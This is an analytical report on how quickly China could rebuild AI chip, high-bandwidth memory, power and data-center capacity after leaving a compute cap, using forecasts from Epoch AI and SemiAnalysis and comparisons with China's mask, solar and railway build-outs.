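That research concerns the whole economy, and counts of physical goods may be more or less reliable depending on who can check them. Passengers can see whether a railway line exists, and foreign customs offices record many of China's solar panels. Mask output in February 2020 is the hardest to verify, because almost all the masks stayed in China. Official counts in that emergency contained errors, and the government admits in a white paper reprinted by China Daily that early reports of Covid cases in Wuhan were late, incomplete and sometimes wrong.

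Such errors change a doubling time fairly little, because it depends on the logarithm of the growth in output. If officials overstated output on February 29 by a quarter, the doubling time rises from 11 days to about 13, and if they reported twice the true figure, it rises to 18. The choice of baseline and starting date therefore matters about as much as a large exaggeration.

### Which causes made the difference

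Accounts of the three build-outs attribute their speed to six main causes: an existing industrial base, guaranteed demand, repeated standard designs, cheap state credit, rivalry among local governments, and access to foreign equipment. Five products are too few to separate six causes statistically, so comparing products that shared most conditions is more useful.

Masks and ventilators are the best pair to compare, because China already made both and the government urgently wanted both in the same weeks. Mask factories could get most of what they needed at home. The ventilator maker Aeonmed relied on Switzerland, the United States and the Netherlands for parts such as valves and turbines, and its foreign suppliers were struggling to get basic parts, according to the World Economic Forum (2020). South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* reports that Beijing's city government cut the wait for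 permits to import key parts from a week to one day, but it couldn't secure the parts themselves. The contrast is good evidence that access to foreign inputs matters. However, ventilators are also more complex and more tightly regulated than masks, and the ministry said that China could not have met world demand even with enough components.

Railways allow a comparison within one program, because the same ministry ordered the track and the trains under the same plan, and state banks lent for both. Chinese firms had long experience of building bridges and ordinary lines, and the first 350 km/h line opened about four years after the plan. The Fuxing train took 13 years. Most of that gap probably comes from the lack of an industrial base for high-speed trains, although designing such a train is harder in any country than repeating a standard viaduct.

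Foreign equipment can make up for a missing domestic industrial base, as it did in solar. Mask production grew from an existing base. Bermingham and Tan reported that a family-owned diaper factory in Quanzhou with 100 employees added two lines that could make 200,000 masks a day. Those of the five products that grew quickly had either a domestic supply chain that included the parts or foreign sellers willing to supply what was missing.

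All five products had strong demand, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without it. Beijing promised to take surplus masks into its reserves, Germany's tariffs supported early solar sales, and the railway ministry was its own customer. Ventilators show that demand alone is not enough. For masks, it is also hard to separate the effect of the state's promise from that of ordinary profit. Ren's *China boosts face mask production capacity by 450 per cent* reported 3,000 new producers in February alone, and Medical Xpress (2020) found that profits kept attracting manufacturers even as material costs rose.

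Standard designs helped with masks, solar panels and viaducts, while ventilator makers each built their own models. But a standard design pays off mainly when producing a great many copies, so we can't separate its effect from that of volume in these cases.

Cheap credit mattered a great deal for railways and solar plants, which were expensive, but very little for mask lines. Grubler and colleagues describe two classic studies of how industrial innovations spread, in which upfront cost, expected profit and differences between industries explained most of the variation in speed. In one, an innovation that cost twice as much had to be 2.3 times as profitable to spread at the same rate. Mask machines were cheap and, for a few months, extremely profitable, which may explain the speed of that build-out better than anything on the list of six.

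Rivalry among local governments was strongest in solar. Cities also competed for railway stations, but provinces shared ownership of the lines and Beijing chose the routes. Rail therefore shows that a build-out can be fast when local rivalry plays a small part. Whether rivalry sped up solar remains uncertain, because the study of city subsidies measures the subsidies' effects, not why cities offered them.

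### Campaigns

In what political scientists call campaign-style mobilization, leaders briefly set aside normal routines and judge officials mainly on one target. The Wuhan hospitals of early 2020 are a well-known example. According to the white paper, the government brought in 40,000 construction workers and several thousand machines, and crews finished a 1,000-bed hospital in 10 days and a 1,600-bed one in 12. Much of the country's other construction had stopped for the holiday and the epidemic, which probably made the workers and machines easier to find. A campaign can quickly bring existing resources together in one place, and some of the work of assembling a data center is of this kind.

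Campaigns work less well when the resource itself is missing, or when officials can hit the target without achieving its purpose. In 1958 Mao Zedong set out to double China's steel output within a year. The official figure did double, to about 11 million tons, but some 3 million tons came from small local furnaces and was mostly useless. In 2010 local governments cut power to factories to meet an energy-saving deadline, and many switched to diesel generators.

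The Soviet record is another reason not to expect too much from central direction. Grubler and colleagues compared how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to change their transport systems, measured from 10% to 90% of the final level. Replacing steam locomotives took 12 years in the United States and 13 in the Soviet Union, and building up all transport networks took 80 years in both. The Soviet railway network did grow faster, in 37 years compared with 54 in the United States, but the Soviet Union built it later and could copy others. The complexity of the system made far more difference than the type of government.

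### The cases that did not become famous

Masks, solar panels and high-speed trains became standard examples of Chinese speed because those build-outs succeeded. Everett Rogers, who founded much of the research on how innovations spread, warned that scholars mostly study successes and leave failures undocumented. Grubler and colleagues apply the warning to cooking fuel, noting that Indonesia quickly moved households to bottled gas while India had no comparable success despite numerous programs. The hydrogen study has the same bias because its 11 build-outs were chosen for their speed.

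China has used similar methods elsewhere with slower results. It began developing its own medium-sized airliner, the C919, in 2008, but the plane didn't carry paying passengers until 2023 and still uses foreign engines. From the 1980s Beijing made foreign carmakers form joint ventures with Chinese partners, much as it later did with train makers, but for decades the partners failed to catch up in petrol cars. Chip making has also progressed more slowly than Beijing planned. Airliners and petrol cars are at least as similar to AI chips as masks and solar panels are, because they too combine many demanding parts, and a weakness in one can hold back the whole product. An estimate for chips based only on the growth rates in the table would probably be too fast.

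## Making new AI chips and memory under state direction

The Chinese state has put more money into chips than into solar factories, and it has been trying for longer. But results have come more slowly, especially in the two parts an AI chip depends on most: the logic die and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it.

### Three national funds and an unfinished fab

In 2014 the central government set up a national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, with 139 billion yuan (about $22 billion). A second fund followed in 2019 with 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) and a third in 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47 billion). Together they come to nearly $100 billion, about twice what China invested in solar manufacturing capacity between 2011 and 2022, though that total is the funds' capital on paper, not the amount they have spent. The funds mostly buy shares in chip companies, and cities and provinces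 run similar funds. A 2015 industrial plan called for Chinese firms to meet 70% of the country's demand for chips by 2025, but they met well under half.

Some of the local money went to people with no experience in the chip industry, such as the founders of Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC). They started the firm in 2017 and promised a 128 billion yuan ($19 billion) plant for 14- and 7-nanometer chips, with backing from a district government in Wuhan. (Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process in nanometers, and a smaller number means denser circuits.) HSMC hired a former head of research at TSMC and received an ASML lithography machine in December 2019, but within weeks it pledged the machine to a bank as security for a loan. The main private investor never paid the capital it had promised. The district took over the firm in late 2020 and dismissed the staff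 a few months later, before the plant had made any chips. Several other city-backed chip projects failed at around the same time.

The city of Hefei made a similar investment in 2016, and it succeeded. The city's investment companies put up 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase of ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, traces CXMT's technology to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed Qimonda's patents, obtained a large archive of its technical documents, and hired engineers from Qimonda, American firms and South Korea. CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. It made its first annual profit in 2025 but still carried 36.65 billion yuan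 ($5 billion) of accumulated losses.

Each firm had funding from a city, but only CXMT had a working technology and people who had run such plants before. CXMT still took nine years to become profitable, even though for most of that time it could buy nearly all the foreign machines it wanted.

### What SMIC can print without EUV

SMIC has never received one of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, the silicon discs that a fab later cuts into dies. It relies on the previous generation, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Their light has a much longer wavelength and can't print the finest lines in a single exposure, so SMIC splits the pattern over several. Each extra exposure takes machine time and creates another chance of misalignment.

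China's state-directed chipmaking has worked better than many Western analysts expected. SMIC began making 14-nanometer chips in 2019, and by 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometer chip from SMIC, about five years after TSMC's first chips of that class. SMIC's best process in mass production now fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing hardware. That is half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's latest generation of chips. Epoch AI expects the gap to stay about twofold through 2030, with SMIC getting no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometers.

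Large dies are harder to make than small ones because a single defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. The share of good dies (the yield) falls exponentially with area. In an example from Epoch AI, a process with a 70% yield on 137 mm² phone chips would have a yield of only 12% on 800 mm² dies. At the same defect rate, the yield would be about 18% for the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in this year's Ascend 950. This is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so these percentages only illustrate the effect.

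SMIC can nevertheless make enough logic dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier SemiAnalysis study, estimated SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Its figure of millions of Ascend dies a month from 20,000 wafers is too high for the 910C, because a wafer holds about 80 of its dies, which makes 1.6 million before any losses. At a yield of 18% and with two dies in each chip, 20,000 wafers a month are still enough for 1.7 million 910Cs a year, about twice as many Ascend chips of all types as Huawei shipped in 2025.

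### Why chips were slower than solar

Chinese chip firms could not buy foreign machines as freely as solar firms had. The Dutch government blocked exports of EUV lithography machines to China in 2019, and since 2022 the United States and its allies have restricted many other chipmaking machines. China can use money to overcome such bans only by funding the development of substitutes, which takes a long time.

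Solar manufacturers can also sell flawed cells at a discount, because a flaw only slightly reduces the electricity a cell makes. The early firms therefore earned money while they learned. But a logic die with a flaw in the wrong place is scrap, although designers can switch off some faulty sections. Low yields made Chinese chips more expensive than better foreign ones, which Chinese buyers could import for years. American export controls have since given domestic chipmakers a home market, which Beijing's plans had not done.

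Chinese chipmakers have also had to catch up with competitors whose chips keep improving, whereas solar panel makers only had to make their panels cheaper. Huawei's best chip does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Catching up might be easier under a compute halt that also slowed chip development elsewhere, because if China left the agreement, it would need to reach a fixed level of computing power rather than keep up with Nvidia.

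### China's own lithography machines

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* described a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers working under false names built it with parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). Asia Times, also drawing on the Reuters investigation, reported that the machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. Beijing wanted chips from it by 2028, but people familiar with the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei coordinates the work, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes.

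South Korean specialists are more skeptical. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reported in October that experts doubt China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said that China announced a less advanced lithography machine some years ago and that he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. The two forecasts are compatible, because a laboratory can print a working chip long before a fab can rely on the machine for continuous production.

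ASML's history supports the longer estimate. This autumn the Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that produces over 15 watts, which it hopes to commercialize in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with about 10 watts in ASML's demonstration machines of 2007. Chipmakers did not start volume production with EUV until 2019. Langdao also seems to measure power at the source, while ASML's figure is what remains after losses, so Langdao may be further behind than it appears. A Chinese program could move faster than ASML did because the method is already proven, but it would also need mirrors, wafer stages and many other parts.

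China is closer to making its own DUV machines. In July, Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that production of a domestic immersion model had begun. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), citing the American news site The Information, said that SMIC, CXMT and the chipmaker Hua Hong would get the first units this year. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had forecast that China would make such machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. That date now looks too late, though the news doesn't quite refute it. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese lithography output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

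The domestic machines also contain foreign parts. *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 based on the Financial Times, says the Shanghai firm Yuliangsheng apparently uses lenses from Germany's Zeiss, possibly bought second-hand. SMIC has tested the firm's machine on 7-nanometer chips, but the machine may need years of adjustment to work as fast as ASML's. Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan thinks progress could be quicker than outsiders expect, because export controls leave Chinese fabs little choice but to help local toolmakers improve.

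### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei gives the most detailed public estimate of what the Chinese industry can now produce. Its model starts with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on the assumption that this is the scarcest part. It estimates how much HBM Huawei can get from each source and assigns that supply to the Ascend chip that can use it. The median estimate is a total of 1.5 million chips for 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei itself expects to ship 1.5 million.

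These chips amount to 880,000 H100e by peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia should make 5.9 million chips totaling 23 million H100e in the same year, so Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the model's confidence intervals.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, phone-type memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
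| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column is a rough split of Epoch AI's total, counting each 950 as half an H100 and assigning the remainder to the 910C. The third row matters most for a rebuild. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a user's question, when a chip does a lot of arithmetic on relatively little data, and its slow memory makes it a poor choice for training. The other foreign supplies may run out or stop. That leaves about 120,000 H100e a year of chips that suit training and contain only Chinese memory, a seventh of the headline figure.

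Several of the inputs are weak. Epoch AI infers the amount of smuggled HBM from unusual revenue at two Asian distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. It also infers the 950PR's memory type from the chip's low bandwidth and a photograph said to show it. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* lists the first product with that chip as having 112 GB of HBM, a term Huawei uses for its own memory design. The bandwidth fits Epoch AI's reading better. The H100e figures also leave out the effect of Huawei's less mature software.

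Two timing assumptions cut Epoch AI's estimate of chips with Chinese HBM for 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026. Epoch AI treats this as the rate at the end of December, not the average for the year, and allows five months from the start of a wafer to a finished AI chip. So only wafers that CXMT starts by July can become chips in 2026. If production rises in a straight line from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, CXMT starts about 86,000 wafers from January to July, compared with 360,000 in a full year at 30,000 a month.

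The five-month lag would also apply after a withdrawal from a compute cap. A wafer has to go through hundreds of steps in order, then stacking, packaging and testing, and extra money does little to speed this up. In 2020 a new line for mask filter fabric was producing 12 days after the decision to build it, whereas even a fully equipped memory plant that got its orders on the day of withdrawal would deliver nothing usable for months.

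### The memory bottleneck

A stack of HBM consists of eight or more thin DRAM dies with thousands of vertical wires running through them. CXMT has to make good dies and then stack them without cracking or warping any. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the dies are good and 70% of the product survives stacking, so about a quarter of the potential output is usable. The yield should be lower for stacks of twelve.

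CXMT makes little HBM because ordinary DRAM is a better use of its wafers. A wafer of ordinary DRAM stores more than three times as much data as a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM extremely profitable. SemiAnalysis's forecast of growth in CXMT's HBM production therefore depends on the government persuading the company to make more. CXMT has not announced plans to do so, and the prospectus for its stock market listing this July does not mention HBM.

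| End of year | Wafers a month for HBM | All CXMT wafers a month | Share for HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

This is a twentyfold rise in three years, with a doubling time of a little over eight months. Solar output doubled every 15 months at its fastest sustained rate, but that was growth of the whole industry, while CXMT would mostly be switching part of an existing industry to a new product. In that respect, the forecast rise is more like the increase in mask production when diaper makers switched to masks.

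Using these wafer figures, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 from Chinese HBM alone, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. It assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon, compete for it. A state rebuilding in a hurry could pool the whole supply, which would be enough for roughly 1.4 million H100e on the same assumptions.

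News from this autumn suggests that the ramp is running late. In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E, a more advanced type of HBM, within two months. Its yields were 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, and in tests the memory performed more like the previous generation. The yields are mildly encouraging because they are no worse than Wang and colleagues assumed for an easier product. The schedule is less encouraging, since HBM that goes into production in December won't be in finished AI chips until about May.

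Tom's Hardware's survey, published on November 25, concludes that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume. Epoch AI also counts on a second supplier, the Wuhan firm XMC, for about an eighth of Huawei's Chinese HBM in 2026. XMC has been building its line since February 2024, but the line is for only 3,000 wafers a month, and nobody has confirmed any output. The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese memory in 2026 is probably too high, unless CXMT has been supplying Huawei with large amounts of an older type of HBM. Such supply is possible, because Huawei doesn't name its supplier. A six-month delay in CXMT's whole ramp would lower the 2028 figure by about a quarter.

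### Where the forecasts differ

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis reach different totals for 2026, even though one takes its wafer figures from the other.

| Forecast | Year | Huawei's output | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 chips | Chinese HBM only |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 240,000 chips | Chinese HBM only |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips | All types and sources of memory |
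| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | Over 5 million chips | HBM for every logic die |
| Epoch AI | 2028 | Just under 1 million H100e | Chinese HBM only |
| Epoch AI | 2030 | 12–18 million H100e | Very fast growth in Chinese DRAM |

The first two rows give similar numbers for different chips. Patel and colleagues counted 910Cs, each of which needs a third more memory than the version of the 950DT in Epoch AI's model, so their September 2025 forecast implied more Chinese HBM than Epoch AI now expects. They also predicted that Huawei could not make even a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, because its stockpile would run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks some of the stockpile lasted into 2026. But the two forecasts differ mainly because of the 950PR, which gets around the shortage by using slower memory. Patel and colleagues considered that option but dismissed it as unsuitable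 for leading models.

The fourth row is SemiAnalysis's estimate of how much Huawei could produce if it had HBM for all the logic dies that Chinese fabs could make. If the estimate is right, the HBM shortage cuts production by more than 90%. SemiAnalysis argues for stricter controls, which gives it a reason to stress how well they work, but Beijing's behavior also suggests that the shortage is serious. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials in the 2025 trade talks asked Washington to relax the limits on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

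The controls were much less effective against stockpiling. The United States announced the HBM rules on December 2, 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, more than half of the 13 million that Chinese firms acquired in all. Japan and the Netherlands have often taken six months or longer to match new American rules on chipmaking machines, which has given Chinese fabs time to place large orders.

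Epoch AI's 2030 figure comes from its most optimistic scenario, which it describes as far rougher than the others. The scenario assumes that Chinese firms start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM. Other estimates put wafer starts at 1.4 million a month, which would reduce the result to 8–13 million H100e. The scenario also relies on a 2029 chip for which Huawei has published no specifications. Even so, it shows how much China's chip output would depend on when it leaves the agreement. A fab network that could make 1 million H100e a year in 2028 might make ten times as many in 2030 if the halt allowed the network to keep growing.

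Huawei sounds more confident than either group of analysts. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reported in September that the next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, would go on sale in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late that year. But *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand. DeepSeek alone wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a data center in Inner Mongolia, half of Epoch AI's estimated total for this year.

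### Which causes of speed carry over

The state could offer chipmakers cheap credit, as it did in the earlier build-outs, but the most important firms no longer need much of it. CXMT made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, more than four times what it sought to raise in its listing. State money would be more useful for covering the cost of defective chips. A private firm hesitates to run a line when it must discard three quarters of the output, but a government in a hurry can pay for four wafers to get one wafer's worth of working chips, as long as there are enough machines to process them.

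The state could also guarantee demand, as it did in the earlier build-outs, but Chinese AI chipmakers can already sell everything they produce. Reuters reported in September that Huawei and three rivals had raised their prices by 20% to 50%. CXMT would need a guarantee, because it would lose money by switching from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Beijing could cover the loss or order the company to switch. State funds and local governments own more than 30% of CXMT, and the third national fund has put $2 billion into it. If CXMT used 40% of its wafers for HBM in 2028 instead of 20%, Huawei's output of AI chips with Chinese memory would roughly double to 2 million H100e, assuming that the stacking plants could handle the increase and SMIC supplied the extra dies. Phone and computer makers would get less memory.

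China's industrial base for AI chips and memory is stronger than its base for high-speed trains was in 2004. It has large DRAM fabs, experienced packaging firms and a contract chipmaker with spare capacity for logic. It lacks the equipment and plants for HBM, which are the equivalent of the filter layer in a mask. CXMT's ordinary lines need extra equipment before they can make HBM, and its stacking plant in Shanghai, which will cost at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion), is not due until the end of this year. XMC's small line has been under construction for almost three years. These timelines are much better guides to how quickly China can build a new memory plant than the mask industry's experience.

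Repeating a standard design should help too. Yields improve as engineers run the same product through the same line and track down each cause of failure, so a rebuild could settle on one chip design and make it in every fab. But engineers lose some of this skill if a line stops. A halt that allowed limited chip production would preserve more of it than one that closed the fabs.

Rivalry among local governments could do harm. China has few engineers who can raise the yield of a 7-nanometer process or an HBM stack, and few lithography machines. HSMC tied up an ASML machine that an experienced fab could have used. If a dozen cities responded to a national call for chips as they did to Xi's climate pledge, they would bid against each other for the same people. Packaging may be an exception, since several established firms compete there with machines that are easier to buy. Patel and colleagues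 think this has sped up the firms' progress. In lithography, Beijing seems to be avoiding such rivalry already by letting Huawei coordinate the suppliers.

Solar manufacturers benefited greatly from buying foreign equipment freely, but chipmakers would not be able to do the same. Today's restrictions are partial. ASML can sell China some DUV machines capable of 7-nanometer work, and Epoch AI finds that the controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding one die to another. If China openly withdrew from a compute cap, it would probably lose those sales, along with spare parts and visits from the manufacturers' technicians. According to the Financial Times report, CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of planned expansion. If Beijing ordered them to expand faster, the stock would run out sooner, and domestic toolmakers could not replace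 it at five machines a year.

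## Power, data centers and working clusters

Chinese chipmakers depend on foreign machines, but China can supply nearly everything else a data center needs. Its firms make the transformers, cables and cooling equipment, and state companies run the grid. But the installed chips have to work as one machine for weeks at a time, and Chinese engineers have had mixed results with that.

### Half a terawatt in a year

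Electricity is the part of a rebuild least likely to cause delay. GMT8 Press' *National Energy Administration* (2026) puts China's generating capacity at 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, up 16.1% in a year. Solar contributed roughly 314 GW of the increase of about 540 GW, wind contributed 119 GW, and coal and gas plants contributed most of the rest. The major power companies spent 598.7 billion yuan ($84 billion) on new capacity in the first nine months of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity up 17.5 pct* (2025).

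Builders finish many plants just before the end of the year. CEEP-BIT's *Weekly Energy News* reports additions of 398 GW from January to October 2025, so about 140 GW must have followed in the last two months. Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts* (2026) puts capacity at 4,010 GW at the end of May 2026, which means growth has slowed from 45 GW a month in 2025 to about 24 GW a month in 2026. The drop is partly seasonal and partly due to the weaker solar market.

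Rated capacity overstates the power a data center could use. Solar and wind made up 323 GW of the additions up to October 2025, based on figures in pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2025). But a Chinese solar plant produces on average only about an eighth of its rated power, and a training cluster runs day and night. Consumption is a better measure because it counts the electricity that plants delivered. China used 10,368 TWh in 2025, 5% more than the year before, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The increase of about 490 TWh equals a constant load of 56 GW.

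### What inefficient chips would draw

Chinese AI chips need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws about 559 kilowatts. Each of its Ascend 910C chips provides about 0.79 H100e, so a cluster of 100,000 H100e would need some 127,000 chips in 330 of these systems. They would draw 185 megawatts, or around 230 with cooling and losses. Nvidia's GB200 systems would need about 80 megawatts before cooling for the same theoretical computing power.

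Even so, the Huawei cluster would use about 2 TWh a year. China's electricity consumption grew by about 240 times that amount in 2025. A cluster ten times as large would use 4% of that growth. The inefficiency therefore costs China money but hardly slows its build-out. Local governments already pay part of the bill. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity costs by up to half for large data centers that use Chinese chips.

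Getting 230 megawatts to a particular site is harder than finding that much power somewhere in the country. The China Electricity Council, the industry's federation, expects supply in 2026 to be sufficient overall but tight in some regions in summer, according to Zhitong Finance's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026), whose title mistranslates the council's name. Where the local grid is too weak, the grid companies would have to build substations and lines. They invested about 608 billion yuan ($85 billion) in 2024. Their 2,260 km line from Hami in Xinjiang to Chongqing began operating in June 2025, 22 months after work started. It can carry 8 GW, enough for about 35 of these clusters. Choosing a site next to an existing power plant could avoid most of this wait, and Beijing could order the grid company to connect the site first.

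### Five months, eighteen months and 122 days

China builds data centers quickly, but the fastest documented cases are small. Wuhan built an AI computing center in about five months in 2021, using prefabricated modules from Huawei. Its first phase had the computing power of only about 100 H100e. The AI company SenseTime began a much larger center in Shanghai's Lingang district in July 2020 and opened it 18 months later, in January 2022, at a cost of 5.6 billion yuan (about $880 million). Neither project was an emergency, and SenseTime built during the pandemic, so a state in a hurry could probably build a center like SenseTime's in less than 18 months.

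In the best-known fast build, Elon Musk's American company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty factory, bought finished servers and brought in gas turbines because the grid could not yet supply enough power. A Chinese builder with a suitable empty building could plausibly come close to that, but only if it had enough chips.

Large diesel backup generators may be harder to get, since many come from foreign makers. But a training run saves its progress regularly and can resume after a power cut, so a training site can operate with fewer generators than a bank's data center.

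### East Data, West Compute

China already has a national plan for where to put its data centers. In February 2022 the NDRC and three other agencies finished approving a program called East Data, West Compute, which names eight regional hubs containing ten data center clusters. Four hubs are in or near the main centers of demand, around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, where land and electricity are cheap and the climate is mostly cool.

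The program divides work by how quickly users need an answer. Payments and video calls stay in the east, close to their users, while storage and non-urgent batch jobs move west. Training can also move west, because no user is waiting for the result of each step. The western hubs therefore suit a training cluster better than most of the work they were first meant to attract.

By June 2024 the eight hubs had received 43.5 billion yuan ($6 billion) of direct investment and had room for 1.95 million server racks, according to the National Data Administration, the agency now in charge of the program. About 63% of the racks had equipment in them. Chinese statistics count a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so the empty 37% represented about 1.8 GW of power capacity. In theory, that could have powered nearly ten of the 185-megawatt clusters described above.

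### The computing centers nobody used

City governments, chip traders and firms with no experience of computing rushed to build AI data centers after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that they had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. It cited Chinese media estimates that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. The rent for a server with eight Nvidia H100s had fallen from 180,000 yuan a month to 75,000. Some centers in Zhengzhou gave out vouchers for free computing and still could not find enough customers.

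Reuters described a similar situation that July, with typical use at only 20% to 30% of capacity. These estimates are rough, and owners asking for help have a reason to overstate their vacancies, but the explanations for the vacancies are believable. Many owners had planned to rent chips for training new models, and most would-be customers gave up training their own once they could use DeepSeek's for free. Customers instead wanted computing for running finished models, preferably near big cities. Some investors had mainly wanted the subsidies, or the cheap power allocation that came with the land. The problem therefore differed from solar's surplus of good factories, because many of these computing centers did not suit the customers their owners could get.

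Beijing first responded by stopping some construction. Reuters counted more than 100 canceled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023, and the NDRC began a national survey of the sector. MIIT and the three state telecom carriers are also linking the centers into a network that can sell their spare capacity, with common technical standards due by 2028. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. Chips have since become scarce, with Huawei unable to meet demand, so some centers that were idle in early 2025 may now be busy.

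### Whether spare buildings would help

A large empty hall with a working grid connection would save a rebuild many months. A few sites in Inner Mongolia or Guizhou might be big enough, but most of the idle centers are much too small. A CloudMatrix 384 system fills 16 racks and averages about 35 kilowatts per rack, 14 times the Chinese standard. An older hall would need heavier wiring, and probably liquid cooling, before it could hold many of these systems.

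The planned national network could send a customer's job to whichever center has room, but it would probably be too slow to make scattered centers work as one cluster for a large training run, which needs constant exchange between chips. Some of the idle centers also have Nvidia chips while others have Huawei chips, and the two run different software. The centers' chips might be more useful to a rebuild than their buildings. A government that had left a compute cap could buy or requisition the chips and move them to one site, if they still worked by then.

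### Huawei's large systems

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips in one rack, and each can send the others 900 gigabytes a second. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips, using copper cables inside each rack and optical links between racks, but each chip sends data at less than half the speed of Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that any chip in the Huawei system can reach any other at full speed.

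Huawei could not keep that property in its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which has 8,192 chips and was due to ship this quarter. The system has eight pods, each with 16 racks of 64 chips. Neighboring chips have fast, direct links, while data for a distant chip passes through several shared connections that may be congested. Huawei advertises one terabyte a second per chip, but that is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and the data may reach its destination much more slowly. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to determine how well the whole system performs.

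Engineers have to arrange a training job so that most of the traffic stays between neighboring chips, which is easier for some models than for others. Even the 8,192-chip SuperPoD is small beside a frontier cluster. At half an H100e per chip, 100,000 H100e would take about 24 SuperPoDs, and the links between them would be slower still. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing its 72-chip rack, so Huawei may well need time to get a system a hundred times that size working reliably.

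### Breakdowns among 127,000 chips

A training run normally stops when a single chip fails. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 127,000 Ascend 910Cs would stop every 24 minutes. Optical links also fail more often than copper ones, and Huawei's design uses many of them. Engineers therefore need software that saves progress often, finds the faulty part, swaps in a spare and restarts the run automatically.

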